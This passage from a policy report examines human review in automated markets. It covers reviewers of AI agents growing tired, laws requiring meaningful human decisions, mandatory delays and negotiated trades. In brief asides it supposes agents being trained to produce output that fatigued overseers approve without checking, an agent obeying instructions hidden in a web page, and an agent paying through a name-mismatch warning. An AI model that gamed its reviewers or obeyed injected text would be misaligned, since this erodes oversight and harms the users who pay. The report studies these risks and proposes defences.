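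Surveys outside Anthropic have had similar findings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavier users also hear of more incidents. The sample came from social media and a paid survey panel, and the answers are self-reported.

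Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault, and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. The paper also cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

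### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures reinforce each other. The user of an agent has to do their own job while approving the agent's steps, judging its results and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can follow, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests, and does less of the underlying work. They gradually lose the skill and the grasp of the situation they would need when something goes wrong.

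Mitchell and colleagues also describe a more speculative possibility, a feedback loop that they do not claim to have observed. AI companies train their models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing such output, and later reviewers would find errors harder to spot.

The evidence for the whole argument is uneven. The testers' decline within a session fits approval fatigue, and the colonoscopy study fits loss of skill. But neither study followed people who had supervised agents for years, and much of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported or comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users counts somewhat against their argument. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply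 that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. They accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise.

Their remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
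| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it as one batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody approves work that they stand to gain from |

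Recording a view first would address the automation bias in the mammogram study, and practising without AI would address the skill loss in the colonoscopy study. Both use up time that firms save by using agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

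In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe oversight saturation, in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Scrutiny fades through automation bias, fatigue and finally disengagement. This can go unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through, so Reid and colleagues want firms to measure it directly. Firms would set a maximum review load for each person and track how long they spend on each item, how often they overrule the agents and how many planted errors they catch. Even a test with 20 planted errors would distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, and should find about 16, from one who performs like Anthropic's testers, and should find about three.

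When the load exceeds the maximum, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If a reviewer can properly handle 50 items an hour and the agents produce 200, the firm needs four reviewers or has to cut the agents to a quarter of their speed. A firm can easily slow agents that do internal work, much as curl limited each contributor to two open patches. Slowing them is harder when a customer's software will buy from someone else in the meantime.

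Reid and colleagues also recommend automatic rules for low-risk actions that a firm can reverse, leaving people to review the risky, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. How much review work this saves depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions entirely for people, partly to maintain the skills needed for review.

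### Laws that require a person

European law has several tests for whether a nominal reviewer counts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because of the word "solely", firms could try to avoid the rule by having a person click to approve each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that the person's involvement must be meaningful, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

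In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information about them from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So having an employee at the lender who nearly always follows the score doesn't take the case outside Article 22. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose doctors sign whatever its software flags would probably struggle to argue that a person had decided.

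The court set no threshold for "strongly", and the rate at which people follow the software would not be a fair one. A lender's staff might follow 97% of scores because they never check them, or because they check carefully and the scores are good. Firms could distinguish these cases by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them, but Article 22 doesn't require this.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less if both people see the software's answer first. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

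These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act, so the rules may never apply to an agent that books advertising or buys shoes. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

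The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in far more circumstances, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature does not exempt a firm from these safeguards.

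A British firm now has less reason to employ someone just to click, and could use the same staff to examine the cases people contest. There would be fewer reviews, and nobody would need to rush them. But this protects only people who know they can object and do so, and many of Cigna's patients paid the bill instead.

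## Delays kept by law and by market rules

Some laws and market rules make everyone wait, whether or not anybody uses the time to check the deal. If reviewers disappear because they are too slow, they should remain where such a delay applies. A law that only requires a reviewer does not necessarily give that reviewer time to read.

### What a shared wait changes

When every seller has to wait, buyers cannot get a quicker answer elsewhere, so a seller loses no sales by reviewing. That alone would make the reviewer worth keeping for the seller with a $5 margin described earlier.

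A required delay gives a firm time for human review, but the firm still has to pay the reviewer. If bad deals are rare enough, the reviewer's wage exceeds the losses that review prevents, and the firm saves money by letting the delay pass without review. The delay also has to be longer than the time a deal spends in the reviewer's queue. The rule fails if buyers can go to a seller it doesn't cover.

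Existing delays differ in where they fall and in who can use them.

| Delay | Where it falls | Length | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US mergers | Before the companies combine | Usually 30 days | Competition authorities |
| US doorstep sales | After the sale | Three business days | The buyer |
| EU distance contracts | After the sale | 14 days | The buyer |
| Suspicious UK payments | Between the order and the transfer | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The payer's bank |
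| US share trades | Between the trade and the exchange of shares for money | One business day | Staff who match and correct records |

### Thirty days before a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government of a large merger and wait before completing it, though they have often signed an agreement by then. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, share the job of reviewing these mergers. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for the year to September 2025 describes the process.

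1. The buyer and the seller each file a form with data about the deal, their industry and their own businesses.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' shares for cash).
3. Staff at both agencies read the filings. If a deal raises concerns, one agency takes it on.
4. That agency can issue a "second request" for documents and data. Once both companies have largely complied, it usually has another 30 days.
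5. The agency can sue to block the deal. If it does nothing, the companies may complete it.

Companies reported 2,006 deals that year, about eight per working day. Of the 1,944 that could have received a second request, one of the agencies initially investigated 189, and 41 received a second request. So the staff screen every deal and study about one in 50 closely. The share rises with deal size, to four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion. This is the weak form of the claim, but the reviewers can stop a deal before it happens.

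Congress required review before a merger is completed because mergers are hard to undo. Companies used to merge first, and the agencies then spent years in court while customers bore the harm. Even when an agency proved that a merger was illegal, judges often would not break up the merged company.

The 30 days are also the reviewers' deadline to respond. According to the FTC (2026), the filing form is meant to help the agencies spot harmful mergers and decide sooner whether they need a second request. A longer form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later, and the government has appealed. Without the longer form, the agencies have the same 30 days but start with less information.

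A mandatory waiting period doesn't ensure that there are enough reviewers. Reported deals more than doubled from 1,637 in fiscal year 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of eligible deals that received a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and then to 1.6% in 2022. Deals worth at least $1 billion made up a slightly larger share of the total in 2021, so a shift toward small deals doesn't explain the fall. The staff seem to have reached their review capacity, although the extra deals may also have raised fewer concerns.

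The agencies can release a harmless deal before the 30 days are up, and in fiscal year 2016 they did so for 80% of the companies that asked. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. Between those dates nearly every deal had to wait the full 30 days, so the suspension is a rough test of whether a longer wait produces more review. Second requests went to 2.1% of eligible deals in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, down from 2.8% in 2016 to 2020. This is unsurprising because the deals that waited longer were mostly ones the agencies would have let through anyway.

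Companies can still gain by acting before the waiting period ends. The oil company EP Energy let its buyers take over much of its daily business before then, and the companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the $1.4 billion price. The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each day of a violation. The wait also depends on the type of bid. It is 15 days for a cash tender offer and generally 30 for an offer of the bidder's own shares, which could give a cash bidder a real advantage in a contest for the same company.

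### Changing one's mind after a sale

Cooling-off rules give buyers time to reconsider after a sale. Under the FTC's rule on doorstep selling, someone who buys goods or services worth $25 or more from a salesperson at home can cancel until midnight on the third business day. The seller must provide a cancellation form. The rule also covers sales of $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairs, but not sales made entirely online. It was meant to protect people from pushy salespeople, not from the speed of computers.

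The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance, including online, without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services. If the trader doesn't tell the buyer about the right, the period is extended by up to 12 months. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal function on it, in effect a button that stays available for the whole period.

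This kind of delay loses no sales because the seller doesn't have to wait before selling. The shoe shop in the earlier example lost more by asking buyers to confirm than it saved on returns, so letting them change their minds afterwards is cheaper. Competitors can't gain by refusing returns, because the law applies to all of them.

Reliable counts of how often buyers use these rights are hard to find. Shops record returns, but a return may rest on the legal right, the shop's more generous policy or a fault in the goods. For doorstep sales, the natural source would be sellers' cancellation records, which they have little reason to publish. It is therefore unclear how much checking buyers do in those three or 14 days. Even if few people use a right, it may still discourage sellers from pushing bad deals, but a count of cancellations would not show this.

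### Holding a suspicious payment

British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, which helps fraudsters who persuade people to send them money. Banks call this authorised push payment fraud, because the victim approves the transfer. A bank ordinarily has until the end of the next business day to complete a payment. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets the bank take up to 72 hours longer.

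If a customer orders a transfer of £8,000 on a Thursday, the bank can hold the payment only if it establishes, by the end of Friday, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. By the same deadline, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. The bank can then hold the payment while it contacts the customer or others, but only for as long as it needs and no later than the end of Wednesday. It pays any interest or charges that the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never sends the money.

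EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* quotes the minister who announced the draft as saying the extra time would help banks "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". The criminal is usually the one in a hurry, and he cannot switch to a faster bank. But the hold is not a fully protected delay, since it applies only to payments that a bank chooses to suspect. A bank that often held payments could annoy honest customers and lose them to one that didn't.

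Since 7 October 2024, another rule has pushed banks the other way by requiring them to refund most individuals, very small firms and charities that fall for these scams, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, according to Frontier Economics, which evaluated the scheme for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before. The PSR (2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers.

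UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, records 248,070 cases and £576.4 million in losses for 2025, an average of about £2,320 per case. If the sending bank refunds half of that, it pays £1,160. If a phone call to the customer costs the bank £10, calling pays for itself when it stops one scam in every 116 calls. The refund rule therefore gives the bank a financial reason to employ a reviewer, who can make the call while the payment is on hold.

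UK Finance reports that losses to these scams rose by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) finds that the monthly value of scams sent through the main instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The figures seem to conflict because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take years to notice, so many of the 2025 claims concern older payments.

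Frontier Economics credits the refund rule with at least part of the fall, since banks with the worst earlier fraud rates improved most. It also warns that it could not isolate the rule's effect, that victims had not yet reported some scams, and that some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Its evaluation did not cover the payment hold. The hold began only 23 days after the refund rule, so comparing fraud before and after cannot separate their effects, and there is no good estimate of how much the hold has saved.

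Under an older scheme, counter staff at banks and post offices learn to recognise customers who may be under a criminal's influence, and call the police. UK Finance credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million in losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, a couple who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van. The police arrested two men. The £58.8 million is the industry's own estimate of losses that never happened, and it comes from counter transactions, where customers have to talk to a person.

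### Share trades settle sooner

Other delays are getting shorter. When someone buys shares on an exchange, the shares and the money change hands later, at settlement. The US cut this interval from two business days to one in May 2024, and the EU and the UK plan to follow on 11 October 2027. A shorter interval reduces both the risk that one side fails before settlement and the money firms have to set aside against that risk.

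Staff use the time between trade and settlement to match the two sides' records, correct mistakes and find the cash. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 trades a day, ten of them have mismatched details, and each takes half an hour to fix. Under a two-day cycle, one person could do this the next morning. Under a one-day cycle, the firm may need somebody to do it that evening, or software that prevents most mismatches, and many firms have probably chosen software.

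Still, a trade binds both sides as soon as they make it, so nobody could use the settlement interval to reconsider, and it was never a human checkpoint in the sense used here. In 2012, when US trades took three days to settle, Knight Capital had no general right to use that time to cancel the millions of trades it had made by mistake.

Regulators shortened the cycle for everyone at once, with much of the industry in favour. Competition between firms cannot shorten a protected delay, but the delay still ties up money or keeps customers waiting, and lawmakers can decide that it is no longer worth keeping.

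### Ten seconds for a euro transfer

Banks in the EU agreed on a scheme for instant payments in 2017, but at least a third of payment providers still didn't offer them when legislators decided to require them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the money to reach the payee's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it has to put the money back in the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to receive such payments since January 2025 and send them since October 2025.

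Ten seconds is too short for a bank employee to investigate a payment. The short time had already undermined human screening of payments for people under EU sanctions. Banks must not move money for anyone whose assets the EU has frozen. Many used to compare the payer and payee of every transfer with the sanctions list, and an employee investigated each possible match. Most matches were false, for example because an innocent person had a similar name. According to the European Union, employees could not finish in time for instant transfers, so banks rejected the flagged payments.

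When reviewers had too little time, the checkpoint in effect refused the flagged transactions. As at Cigna, the software's flags became decisions because nobody examined them, and most of the flags at these banks were wrong.

The regulation replaced this check instead of giving it more time. Each bank must now compare its customers with the list at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any change to the list. During an instant transfer, neither bank may check the payer or payee against the list.

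| | Screening each transfer | Screening customers |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a check | Every payment | A new day or a change to the list |
| Whose names a bank checks | Its customer's and the other party's | Its own customers' |
| What a false match does | Stops a payment, each time | Raises one question about one customer |
| Time to resolve it | Seconds | As long as the bank is willing to leave the account open or blocked |

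Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1,000 of them share a name with somebody on the list, and each makes 20 transfers a month. Screening every transfer would raise 20,000 false alarms a month, not counting those for payees. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 1,700 hours, and no review would finish within ten seconds. Screening the customers instead would raise 1,000 alarms, which the bank could review once in about 83 hours. An employee can compare dates of birth or ask for a passport, and the result holds until the list or the customer's details change.

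The new check works because a person's sanctions status is the same for every payment they make that day. Each bank now also relies on the other to have screened its own customers. A newly listed customer can still send money between the moment the listing takes effect and the moment the bank finishes checking. If checking takes an hour, the customer has time to make many ten-second payments.

Banks can't keep the old check as an extra precaution. The regulation requires member states to set maximum fines of at least 10% of annual turnover for breaches of the article that contains both the daily duty and the ban. The ban stops cautious banks from rejecting payments that others accept, but it applies only to screening for EU asset freezes and prohibitions on providing funds. Banks may still screen each transfer to comply with other sanctions, national lists and rules against money laundering,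 so some false alarms will continue.

Banks must report each year what share of payments they reject because of these sanctions, and the first reports covered the period from October 2022. The Commission has until 9 October 2028 to assess whether the new arrangement prevents needless rejections. Until it publishes those figures, the benefit is reasonable to expect but unconfirmed.

This is one of the clearest cases so far for the weak form of the claim. Reviewers now check customers rather than single transactions and have more time, and a review can still result in a frozen account. The pressure came from a deadline that banks first chose and lawmakers then made compulsory, not from fast counterparties taking business from the banks that checked.

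### A check before the clock starts

Daily screening can't catch fraud, because an honest customer may send one payment to a landlord and the next to a criminal. The regulation added a check of the payee's name to guard against fraud and errors. After the payer enters the details, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. If they almost match, the payer sees the name on the account. If they don't match, the payer gets a warning but can still send the payment.

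The ten seconds begin only when the bank receives the order, and the name check happens before the payer can authorise it. A payer can therefore think about a warning for an hour without breaking any deadline. The regulation allows time for a human decision by placing it before the ten seconds start, much as advertisers set their limits before an auction.

The check has two weaknesses. Businesses that submit many payments as one package can opt out of it, although a clerk approving 500 invoices is unlikely to notice one changed account number. It also does not help when the criminal gives his real name. UK Finance separates scams that divert a payment meant for somebody else, which name checks may help to stop, from scams in which victims pay the person they meant to pay. Diverted payments fell from over half of British losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to the other kind,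 such as fake investments and romances, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

Customers can also set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day. But they can raise it at any time before placing an order, so a criminal who has persuaded someone to pay £20,000 can also persuade them to raise the limit. A one-day wait before increases take effect would make the limit far more useful against fraud and would only slightly inconvenience honest payers.

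### When an agent did the buying

All these delays depend on somebody noticing the transaction in time. When an AI agent buys for an absent user, the user can use a delay only if they notice the purchase and act before the delay ends.

| Purchase or payment | When the time starts | Would an absent user find out in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods from an EU trader | On delivery | Usually, because a parcel arrives |
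| A service or subscription from an EU trader | On the day of the contract | Only if the user reads a message about it |
| EU tickets for a concert on a fixed date | No right to withdraw | Finding out doesn't help |
| UK bank transfer | When the bank receives the order | Yes, if the bank suspects fraud and the user reads its notice |
| US share trade | At the trade | Finding out doesn't help |

The EU right works well when agents buy goods. A user who opens the box and finds shoes they already own still has almost the full 14 days to cancel the purchase. The second snowboard in Anthropic's marketplace would have been harder to return even in Europe, because a colleague sold it and the right covers only purchases from traders.

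The protection is weakest where speed matters most. In the concert example, the user cannot stop to approve the seats because of rival buyers' software, and tickets for a fixed date are exempt from the right. The exemption is sensible because a seat returned the day before the show may stay empty. But the user then can neither review the purchase beforehand nor cancel it afterward.

For services, a simple summary could provide much of the human review. If an agent sends its user a list of purchases every Sunday, the user has at least a week to withdraw from any contract with a 14-day limit. Under a three-day limit, the list would come too late for many purchases, because a user could cancel a Monday purchase only until Thursday. The list also has to be short enough to read. An agent that makes five purchases a day has 70 open at any time under a 14-day limit, and reviewing each for two minutes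 would take more than two hours.

The British payment hold helps only in limited cases. The bank needs grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer, so it can't hold a payment just because an agent bought the wrong thing. A payment might qualify if the agent followed instructions hidden in a web page and the bank noticed. The hold also excludes payments initiated by or through the payee, which include ordinary card purchases. If the agent manages the user's messages, it may also read and answer the bank's notice, even though the agent itself may have been manipulated.

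Name checks raise the same problem. The warning goes to whoever enters the payment details, and the regulation is written for a person who can hesitate. An agent could compare the names more carefully than its user would, or it could treat the warning as a routine step and pay anyway. The user can prevent such a payment by telling the agent beforehand to stop at any mismatch, provided ordinary software enforces the instruction.

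Agents could also make the delays more expensive for sellers. The withdrawal button makes it easy for software to cancel as well as to buy, so an agent could order five sizes of shoe and send four back. The buyer normally pays the return postage, which discourages this, unless the shop has promised free returns. At the earlier figure of $25 a return, four returned pairs would cost the shop $100, more than three times the $30 it earns on the pair the user keeps.

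## Deals that people still arrange in automated markets

People still arrange about two-thirds of the biggest trades in US investment-grade corporate bonds (the debt of companies with good credit ratings), although no law makes investors wait before they trade and dealers' software answers many of their requests in seconds. People also negotiate large blocks of shares and whole seasons of television advertising. Some of these slower methods are useful to the people involved, while others remain only because nobody has replaced them yet.

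### Two ways to sell a bond

Most corporate bonds do not trade on an exchange. An investor such as a pension fund trades with a bank or another dealer, either by phoning dealers one at a time or by sending an electronic request for quotes (RFQ) to many at once. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) compared the two methods across 1.8 million trades from January 2010 to April 2011. The electronic trades took place on MarketAxess, where the investor chooses the dealers and sets a deadline. The dealers send sealed prices, which the investor sees together at the deadline. The investor can then take the best price or refuse them all.

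This kind of auction leaves time for a person to review the trade, because dealers don't win by answering first. About 30% of the auctions ended without a trade, but only 7.3% drew no response from any dealer. So in more than a fifth of auctions, the investor apparently received at least one price and turned it down.

| Trade size | Share of trades by auction | Auctions that no dealer answered | Saving compared with the phone |
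|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 6.5% | 5.9% | 55.0 basis points |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 26.1% | 7.7% | 27.3 basis points |
| $1 million to $5 million | 21.9% | 9.8% | 4.5 basis points |
| $5 million or more | 3.6% | 15.1% | 2.8 basis points |

Hendershott and Madhavan adjusted the savings for credit rating, industry and date, among other things. When they also adjusted for each bond's age, maturity and issue size, the saving on the largest trades disappeared.

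They explain the choice between auction and phone mainly by information leakage. An investor who asks 24 dealers for a price tells 24 firms that a large seller is in the market. If none of them bids, the investor has to phone a dealer who may already have lowered the price. In a simplified form of their model, the auction is the better choice if

(1 − *q*) × saving > *q* × cost of leakage

where *q* is the chance that no dealer answers. For trades of $5 million or more, the phone wins once leakage costs more than about 16 basis points, or $7,900 on a $5 million trade. A dealer who knows that a large seller is stuck could easily take that much. For trades of $100,000 to $1 million, leakage would have to cost about 3.3% of the trade's value. Hendershott and Madhavan consider costs on that scale implausible, and suggest that smaller investors stay on the phone because they do not want to pay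 for the connection to the platform.

Leakage can also hurt the investor when the auction succeeds. Baldauf and Mollner (2024), in *Competition and Information Leakage*, show in a model that each extra dealer adds competition but also a firm that may lose the auction and then trade ahead of the winner. This would explain why investors often limit the number of dealers they contact, and why some ask for both a buying and a selling price to hide whether they want to buy or sell. In the 2010–2011 data, investors were only slightly more cautious with large trades, contacting an average of 24.0 dealers for the largest and 27.7 for the smallest, although the most cautious investors had probably already chosen to trade by phone.

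### How much has moved since

Electronic trading grew from 8% of US investment-grade bond trading in 2013 to about half now, according to a report listed on Coalition Greenwich's *In the news* page. The share varies widely by type of bond.

| US market | Electronic share of volume | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (Treasuries) | 61% | October 2026 |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds | 53% | June 2026 |
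| High-yield (riskier) corporate bonds | 34% | June 2026 |
| Municipal bonds | Nearly 21% | First quarter of 2026 |

The figures come from Jakubowski's *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (2026), The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* and The Bond Buyer's *Muni market continues to adopt electronic trading* (2026). The differences between the markets suggest that people continue to arrange trades longest where bonds are harder to trade, but these markets also have different customers. Hendershott and Madhavan cite a better test, a 2006 study of Treasuries. Once a newer issue replaced a bond and fewer people wanted it, trading in that bond moved from electronic systems back to human brokers. The borrower and the security stayed the same, so the likely reason is that the bond had become harder to trade.

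The electronic share of corporate bond trading has grown in steps. It barely changed between 2024 and 2025, as The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* reports, and was also nearly flat from 2015 to 2017.

Large trades have changed more than the average trade. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) cites Barclays figures for investment-grade bond trades of $5 million or more. Requests for quotes and portfolio trades (many bonds sold as one package) accounted for 35% of these at the end of 2025, up from 7% a little less than a decade earlier. Barclays' analysts think the share could reach 60%, which would take about nine more years at the same pace.

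These figures overstate how far people have withdrawn, because a trade can count as electronic even if two people arranged it. Some traders agree a deal by phone or chat and then enter it on a platform to simplify the paperwork, according to *Roundtable debate* (Barnes, 2026), an account of a discussion among bond investors that MarketAxess supported. Conversely, an investor may phone a dealer whose price comes from an algorithm.

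### Why a large block of shares stays off the screen

The leakage problem is clearer in share markets, because anyone can see the offers on an exchange. Suppose a fund wants to sell 500,000 shares that last traded at $20, and buyers on the exchange will take 10,000 shares at each cent below that. Selling everything at once would push the price down to $19.50. The fund would receive an average of $19.745 a share, or $127,500 less in total than if it had sold every share at $20.

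Selling slowly gives buyers time to return, but other traders may notice the order. If one of them sells 100,000 shares first, he uses up the ten best prices, and the fund loses another $50,000. A broker who quietly finds one pension fund willing to buy the whole block at $19.90 limits the seller's total cost to $50,000, even if the search takes all afternoon.

Fast traders cannot race for a stale quote from this slow seller, because it does not offer a price that anyone can take. It reveals nothing until it has chosen whom to tell. Hendershott and Madhavan cite research on such negotiated share trades, including a 2004 comparison by Bessembinder and Venkataraman, which found that investors use the electronic market for easier trades and brokers for harder ones.

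### The closure of the New York trading floor

The closure of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading floor in March 2020 was a rare, unplanned chance to measure the effect of removing people from an automated market. The NYSE is the only US stock exchange that still has human floor traders alongside its software. Floor brokers carry out orders for clients, and designated market makers keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them. After several people tested positive for Covid-19, the exchange's owner announced on 18 March that it would close the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Trading continued by computer alone from 23 March.

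*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared changes in NYSE shares after the exchange's floor closed with changes in similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor. It attributed only the difference to the closure, and found that spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) widened and pricing errors grew. The University at Buffalo (2023) puts the rise in pricing errors at 2 to 6%. If a share's price normally strayed 5 cents from its underlying value, it would have strayed 5.1 to 5.3 cents without the floor.

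The effect is small, and the timing makes it harder to isolate. Markets were in turmoil that March, and the Federal Reserve announced vast new support on the day the floor closed. Nasdaq lists more technology companies and fewer banks and oil companies, so the crisis may have affected the two groups differently even after matching. The floor reopened in two stages, which allows a further check. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, and some designated market makers followed on 17 June, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. Ringgenberg and colleagues compared the two reopenings and concluded that people talking in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

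An early draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that the benefits of floor traders were largest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complex. These auctions collect orders and set one price at a scheduled time, so being a few microseconds faster seems to matter least then.

However, Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the close. They found that price changes in the NYSE's closing auction were more likely to reverse than those on Nasdaq. The NYSE lets investors add late orders through floor brokers, and these can create a sudden surplus of buyers or sellers. Hu and Murphy also cite the 2020 closure as evidence that the late orders cause the reversals. Both studies may be right, since floor traders could narrow spreads and still distort the final price. But the special right to submit late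 orders gives brokers a reason to be on the floor that does not depend on skill.

Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020) reported in May that closing the NYSE's floor had not caused a significant drop in the exchange's market share. The exchange could probably have run without a floor for years, but it chose to reopen it. NYSE (2020) argued at the time that the floor gave investors the best market quality, though the exchange also has an interest in promoting what sets it apart from its rivals.

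### Advertising that people agree and software delivers

Open advertising auctions leave no time for a person to approve a purchase, but advertisers can talk to a publisher before any auction starts.

| Arrangement | What people agree | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Private marketplace | Which buyers may bid, and the lowest price | Runs an auction for each impression among those buyers |
| Guaranteed deal | The number of impressions, the price and the dates | Delivers the impressions on schedule |
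| Television upfront | Advertising time for the coming season, its price and the expected audience | Helps to place the advertisements and count viewers |

In the yearly upfront, US television networks present their new programmes and sell much of the next season's advertising time, mostly to agencies that negotiate for many advertisers. Both sides use professional negotiators, and the talks can last weeks.

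Private marketplaces accounted for most of the spending in ANA's benchmark in mid-2025. People had arranged the terms of access to these marketplaces, but not each purchase. Once a publisher and an agency have agreed, the publisher's system adds an identifier to each bid request so that the agency's software can match the request to the deal. The invitation to a marketplace may also be a standard offer that a publisher sends to dozens of buyers.

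A guaranteed advertising deal leaves less to the auction. Suppose an airline buys 10 million impressions over 30 days, or about 333,000 a day. If the publisher has delivered only 2.5 million after ten days, its software has to raise the rate to 375,000 a day. Nobody approves those impressions one by one, but the publisher still owes the airline the rest. Television networks often make similar deals, providing extra advertising time if the audience is smaller than promised.

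### What keeps people in the deal

Deal size matters because a person's time costs roughly the same whatever the deal is worth. In early 2026, the gap between buying and selling prices on bond trades above $5 million was about 4.7 basis points, according to MarketAxess data cited by Treasury & Risk. A dealer who earns half of that makes $1,175 on a $5 million trade, which easily covers the $25 cost of 15 minutes of a trader's time at $100 an hour. With the same gap, a $100,000 trade would earn the dealer $23.50, which is less than the trader's time costs.

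The size of a deal doesn't fully explain whether people still negotiate it. A trader's wage was as small a share of a block trade in 2016, when people handled 93% of block trades, as it is today. But algorithms can now take on more risk. Morgan Stanley's can trade up to $12 million at a time, according to Treasury & Risk.

| Cause | Evidence that it keeps people involved | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
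| Size | Large deals can pay for a person's time | Good, but the size that software can handle keeps rising |
| Information leakage | Investors send few of the largest bond trades to auction, and more of those auctions fail | Good for blocks, poor for small trades |
| Unusual terms | Treasuries return to human brokers when they become harder to trade | Good, because it follows the same bonds over time |
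| Trust | Floor brokers' clients give them latitude, and traders doubt some dealers' electronic offers | Mostly what participants report |
| Someone to hold responsible | Guaranteed advertising deals name who makes up a shortfall | Weak, since a contract can do this without a negotiator |

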